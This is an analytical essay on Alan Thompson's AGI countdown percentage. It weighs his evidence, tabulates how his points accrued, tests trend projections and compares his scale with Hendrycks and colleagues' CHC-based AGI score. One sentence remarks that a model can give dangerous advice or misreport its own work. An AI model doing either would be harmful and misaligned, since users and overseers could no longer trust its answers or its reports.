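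Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), put Argon's rate at 4%, which means that Argon nearly always declined to answer when it didn't know. The firm reported much higher rates for other leading models. On the same page, it gave 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and in November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A model can therefore be as cautious as Argon, but users can't assume that any given leading model is.

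Thompson compares Argon's 4% rate with how often people lie. This is unfair because a liar says something they believe to be false, whereas a model that guesses may have no idea whether it is right. A lying rate might also count lies per day or per conversation, while Argon's rate covers only questions it couldn't answer. A better comparison would be to give ordinary people the same questions, let them say "I don't know", and count how often they gave a wrong answer instead. They might well do worse than Argon, which would support Thompson's case.

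Even then, the test would cover only part of the milestone, which also requires AI to be helpful and harmless. A model can be careful about facts and still give dangerous advice or misreport its own work.

### One machine or several?

Thompson credits Argon with truthfulness and Helix 2.5 with making coffee, and his evidence about furniture photographs comes from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown one machine doing all of these things. His rule that "No single platform is required" allows abilities shown by different systems to count together, although each of his definitions describes "a machine".

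AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. The society, which publishes a journal on AGI, was responding to claims by NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, or might have. OpenAI had also just announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it, so the society warned against crediting Astra with abilities shown across several systems.

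The society's principle is right for Thompson's definition too. A town may have a surgeon, a carpenter and a pianist without having anyone who can do all three jobs. Thompson's rule makes more sense for tracking what AI as a whole can do, which matters to an employer who can buy several systems. It doesn't show that one machine has general ability, because much of the difficulty is in using different skills together. For example, a robot making coffee has to understand when a guest changes their mind about the milk, even while its hands are full.

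One machine may still contain several models. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model plans, talks, and gives instructions in ordinary language to a second model, which moves the robot. DeepMind built and tested the two together, so it's reasonable to credit the combination. The software around a model can also matter. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between steps. Here too, the testers ran the model and software together.

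Helix 2.5 is further from a single general machine than its three chores suggest. Figure made a separate control model for each chore from one pretrained base, according to a post on a Korean programming forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). 腾讯科技 reports that Figure built the earlier Helix 02 on an existing model trained on images and language, but pretrained Helix 2.5 from scratch, using only Index. The robot that earned the 99th point therefore did not start with the broad knowledge of the language models that earned many of the others.

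## What does the percentage measure, and can it date AGI?

A reader could take 99% in at least three ways: as the share of AGI's required abilities that machines now have, as the probability that AGI has arrived or soon will, or as the share of the waiting time that has passed. The choice matters to anyone who plans around the number. Under the third reading, little of the wait remains, but under the first, the last 1% of abilities could still take a long time, just as the last clue of a crossword can.

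Thompson uses the first reading. He ties each rise to something a system did or, occasionally, to something a company planned. In *The Memo*, Thompson (2026) wrote that the August rise to 98% was "based on this achievement", meaning Gemini Robotics 2. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, he refers to the "remaining gaps to 100%" and names the missing abilities.

A probability of AGI would need a deadline, because AGI is far more likely to arrive within a century than within a week, but Thompson doesn't give one. A probability should also fall after setbacks. His log includes some poor robot results, but the percentage has never fallen.

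The waiting-time reading gives inconsistent dates for AGI when applied to the older figures. Suppose the wait began in 1948, the date of the Turing work that Thompson credits within the first ten points. If the 75 years to the end of 2022 were 39% of the wait, AGI would arrive around 2140. The 88% figure two years later would bring that forward to about 2035, and the 99% figure in September 2026 to mid-2027, so the expected date would have moved by more than a century in under four years.

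### A share of what?

Thompson publishes no weights or formula on the page, so nobody else can calculate the figure from his evidence. As a rough check, the table below shows what the score would be if the 15 rows of his ability table counted equally. The countdown values are those he gave when he logged GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at the end of 2024 and 2025, and in September 2026.

| Column in the ability table | Rows with a tick | Equal-weight score | Countdown |
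|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini | 8 | 53% | 61% |
| LLM + Robot (2024) | 10 | 67% | 88% |
| 2025 | 11 | 73% | 96% |
| 2026 | 14 | 93% | 99% |

The two scores nearly match for GPT-4, probably by chance, and then diverge. For 2025, Thompson left truthfulness, taste, coffee and furniture unticked, yet the countdown reached 96%. The three ticks he added for 2026 would be worth 20 points with equal weights, but the countdown rose by only three points. He may give the cognitive rows more weight than the physical ones, but he added nothing when he declared truthfulness, a cognitive milestone, cleared.

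It isn't clear what the last percentage point requires either. In October 2026 he wrote that it "rests on a single demonstration" of multi-step assembly, which he thought looked imminent. In November he logged a new touch system for robots and noted that temperature and texture were "still open". If the October statement is right, a robot could bring the countdown to 100% by building a bookcase, even if no machine could yet taste or feel heat.

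Other researchers do publish their weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a way to interpret AI performance, gives half of its score for generality to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A model that reasoned perfectly but had no sensorimotor ability would score 50%. Giving sensorimotor ability a half is no more correct than giving it a fifth, but because the weights are published, readers who prefer a fifth can recalculate the score.

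### Where the points came from

Thompson's own log is the best check on the countdown, although he sometimes edits it. The next table matches each rise to the earliest entry with the new value. A rise counts as a robot result if its entry is mainly about a robot or a model that controls one. Genie 2, which generates virtual worlds that could train robots, is a borderline case and counts as "other".

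| Period | Value at the end | Rise | From robots | From other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64% | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| 2024 | 88% | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 2025 | 96% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2026, to September | 99% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total since the end of 2022 (39%) | | 60 | 18 | 42 |

Thompson gave nine points for robots in 2023 and 2024 together and another nine in the following 21 months, while points for other results fell from 40 to two. The countdown slowed because he largely stopped giving points for language models, even though they kept improving quickly. A reader who saw only the percentage might have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

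### Extending the trend to 100%

The countdown has slowed since the end of 2024, so a straight-line projection made then would have put 100% too early. It had risen by 49 points in the previous two years, or 24.5 a year, and had 12 left to go. At that rate it would have reached 100% around the end of June 2025. It stood at 94% then and took almost 15 more months to reach 99%.

The line failed because the points did not all require the same amount of work. Most of the earlier points came from models improving at language, mathematics and images, but most of the remaining ones depended on robots, which had added only four or five points a year.

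The later figures better fit a different curve, in which the gap to 100% shrinks to a third of its size each year. The gap was 36 points at the end of 2023, 12 a year later and 4 a year after that. It then fell to 1 by September 2026. But a gap that shrinks this way never closes completely. Depending on the curve chosen, the log can therefore support a prediction that the countdown will reach 100% very soon or that it never will.

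Some readers tried this in 2023, and Thompson posted their four dates on the page, all of which have passed.

| Made in | Reader | Method | Date for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | Gave the log to GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55 | Polynomial regression (fitting a curve) | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan | Chart | July 2026 | 97% to 98% |
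| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | Gave the log to GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

Xiloj's second attempt used more data than the first but had a larger error. The countdown had just jumped eight points in a month because of Gemini Ultra and FunSearch, which presumably made the predicted date earlier. BeginningInfluence55 came closest, but an error of one percentage point could still put the date off by years.

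Unlike the countdown, the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* each have an event, a deadline and odds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They also expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human AI researchers, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

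The group also relies partly on extending trends, and its methods give different dates for the AI researcher. One uses staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. Another uses how much of its research Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027. The group's model had also just done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up in AI progress that the group now infers from an outside estimate.

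But people can check a dated forecast afterwards. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared their group's earlier scenario with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Nobody can grade the countdown this way, because Thompson never committed it to a date.

The two also measure different things. For example, AI could automate every office job while the countdown stayed at 99% because no robot could assemble a bookcase.

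### A rival percentage

The closest comparison is the score in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also runs to 100%. The paper requires an AGI to have at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

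Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10%.

| Ability | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new puzzles, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
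| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
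| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Thompson quotes 58% for GPT-5, the published total when he wrote. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model 5% for working memory in their summary, but the parts in their detailed table added up to 4%. They later corrected the total to 57%.

The scoring still involves judgement. People mark the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. But because they divide each ability into smaller parts with stated values, a critic can point to the mark that seems wrong. For example, in memory retrieval, GPT-5 got 4% out of a possible 6% for fluency and none of the 4% available for avoiding made-up facts.

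Thompson compares these scores with his own 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for o3. Hendrycks and colleagues score one model at a time, but Thompson's percentages are running totals across different systems. The 88% was his total when OpenAI announced o3, and it includes points for a video generator and several robots, whose abilities o3 lacked.

The percentage also depends on how much weight each ability gets. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a model without long-term memory storage can't score above 90%. Thompson had the countdown at 95% in October 2025, when leading models still couldn't keep learning after training. A month later he added one point for Nested Learning, a research method aimed at that problem. The two scales also differ on working memory. Thompson gives GPT-4 a tick for recalling about seven items, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it 2% out of a possible 10%, because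 it managed the task with text but not with sounds or images.

### Thompson's objections

Thompson published a critique of the paper on 16 October 2025. He mainly objects that its target is an expert rather than the median human. The paper's bar is higher than his. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, which is more than having a degree. But they limit the test to abilities that well-educated people often have, and don't expect one machine to match the combined knowledge of all such people.

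The higher bar also explains little of GPT-5's low score. The median adult would probably struggle most with the calculus, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics. It lost ten points on storing memories, which ordinary people do whenever they remember what a friend said yesterday. Lowering the standard to the median adult would help GPT-4 more, since it lost six points on mathematics.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its comparison group precisely. It is more critical of the definition for not making clear whether a machine may wait for a person to prompt it.

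Thompson also attacks CHC theory as "highly controversial". He cites a 2019 call for the "annulment of this arranged but unhappy marriage" of ideas, and a remark by Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors, that general intelligence is a statistical artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they also refer readers to two 2019 papers on its strengths and limitations. Their score adds up ten separate abilities, so it depends little on whether a single general intelligence exists.

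This objection also causes problems for Thompson. Hendrycks and colleagues report that almost all major intelligence tests given to people individually moved towards CHC theory in the late 1990s and 2000s. Thompson includes an average IQ in his own list of abilities and uses IQ tests to argue that intelligence needs a body. He would do better to ask whether a map of human abilities suits machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

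Thompson has a stronger case on physical abilities, where CHC theory, which he rejects, gives him some support. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these abilities out because they want to measure the mind itself, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", but the theory doesn't require this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts 16 broad abilities in a standard account of the theory, including smell, touch and movement, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones.

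But accepting his point would widen the gap between the two percentages. If all 16 abilities had equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on the six that the paper omits, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

Thompson's last objection is that the choice of authors biases the paper, "particularly a long-time AI critic from NYU". Gary Marcus is the only one of the 33 authors from NYU. The others include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Thompson doesn't identify a score that Marcus or anyone else distorted. Since the tasks and marks are public, he could have regraded GPT-5 himself, which would have been much better evidence of bias.

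Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total. The same advice would suit the countdown, because its last percentage point may include several abilities that people use every day.

### Superintelligence before AGI

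Thompson prints the countdown at the top of each issue of *The Memo*, above a score from his ASI checklist of 50 indicators of superintelligence. His message is that average human ability is close and that superintelligence will follow. In December 2024, with the countdown at 84%, Thompson (2024) gave the checklist score as 0 out of 50 and added "no expected movement until post-AGI". Thompson (2026) repeated the score and the remark on 16 January, when the countdown reached 97%.

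In the same January issue, he wrote that AI was "filling up my ASI checklist" by solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Presumably he meant progress on indicators he had not yet marked complete. By 14 August, Thompson's checklist stood at 2 out of 50 and his countdown at 98%, and the remark about waiting for AGI no longer appeared.

His expectation failed because AI didn't develop in the order the two scores imply. AGI, as he defines it, requires ordinary physical skills, but a model without a body can already make discoveries that few people could. He now says on the countdown page that he updates the checklist more often than the countdown. By August he had stopped tracking mathematics on the checklist because he considered it "a solved problem".
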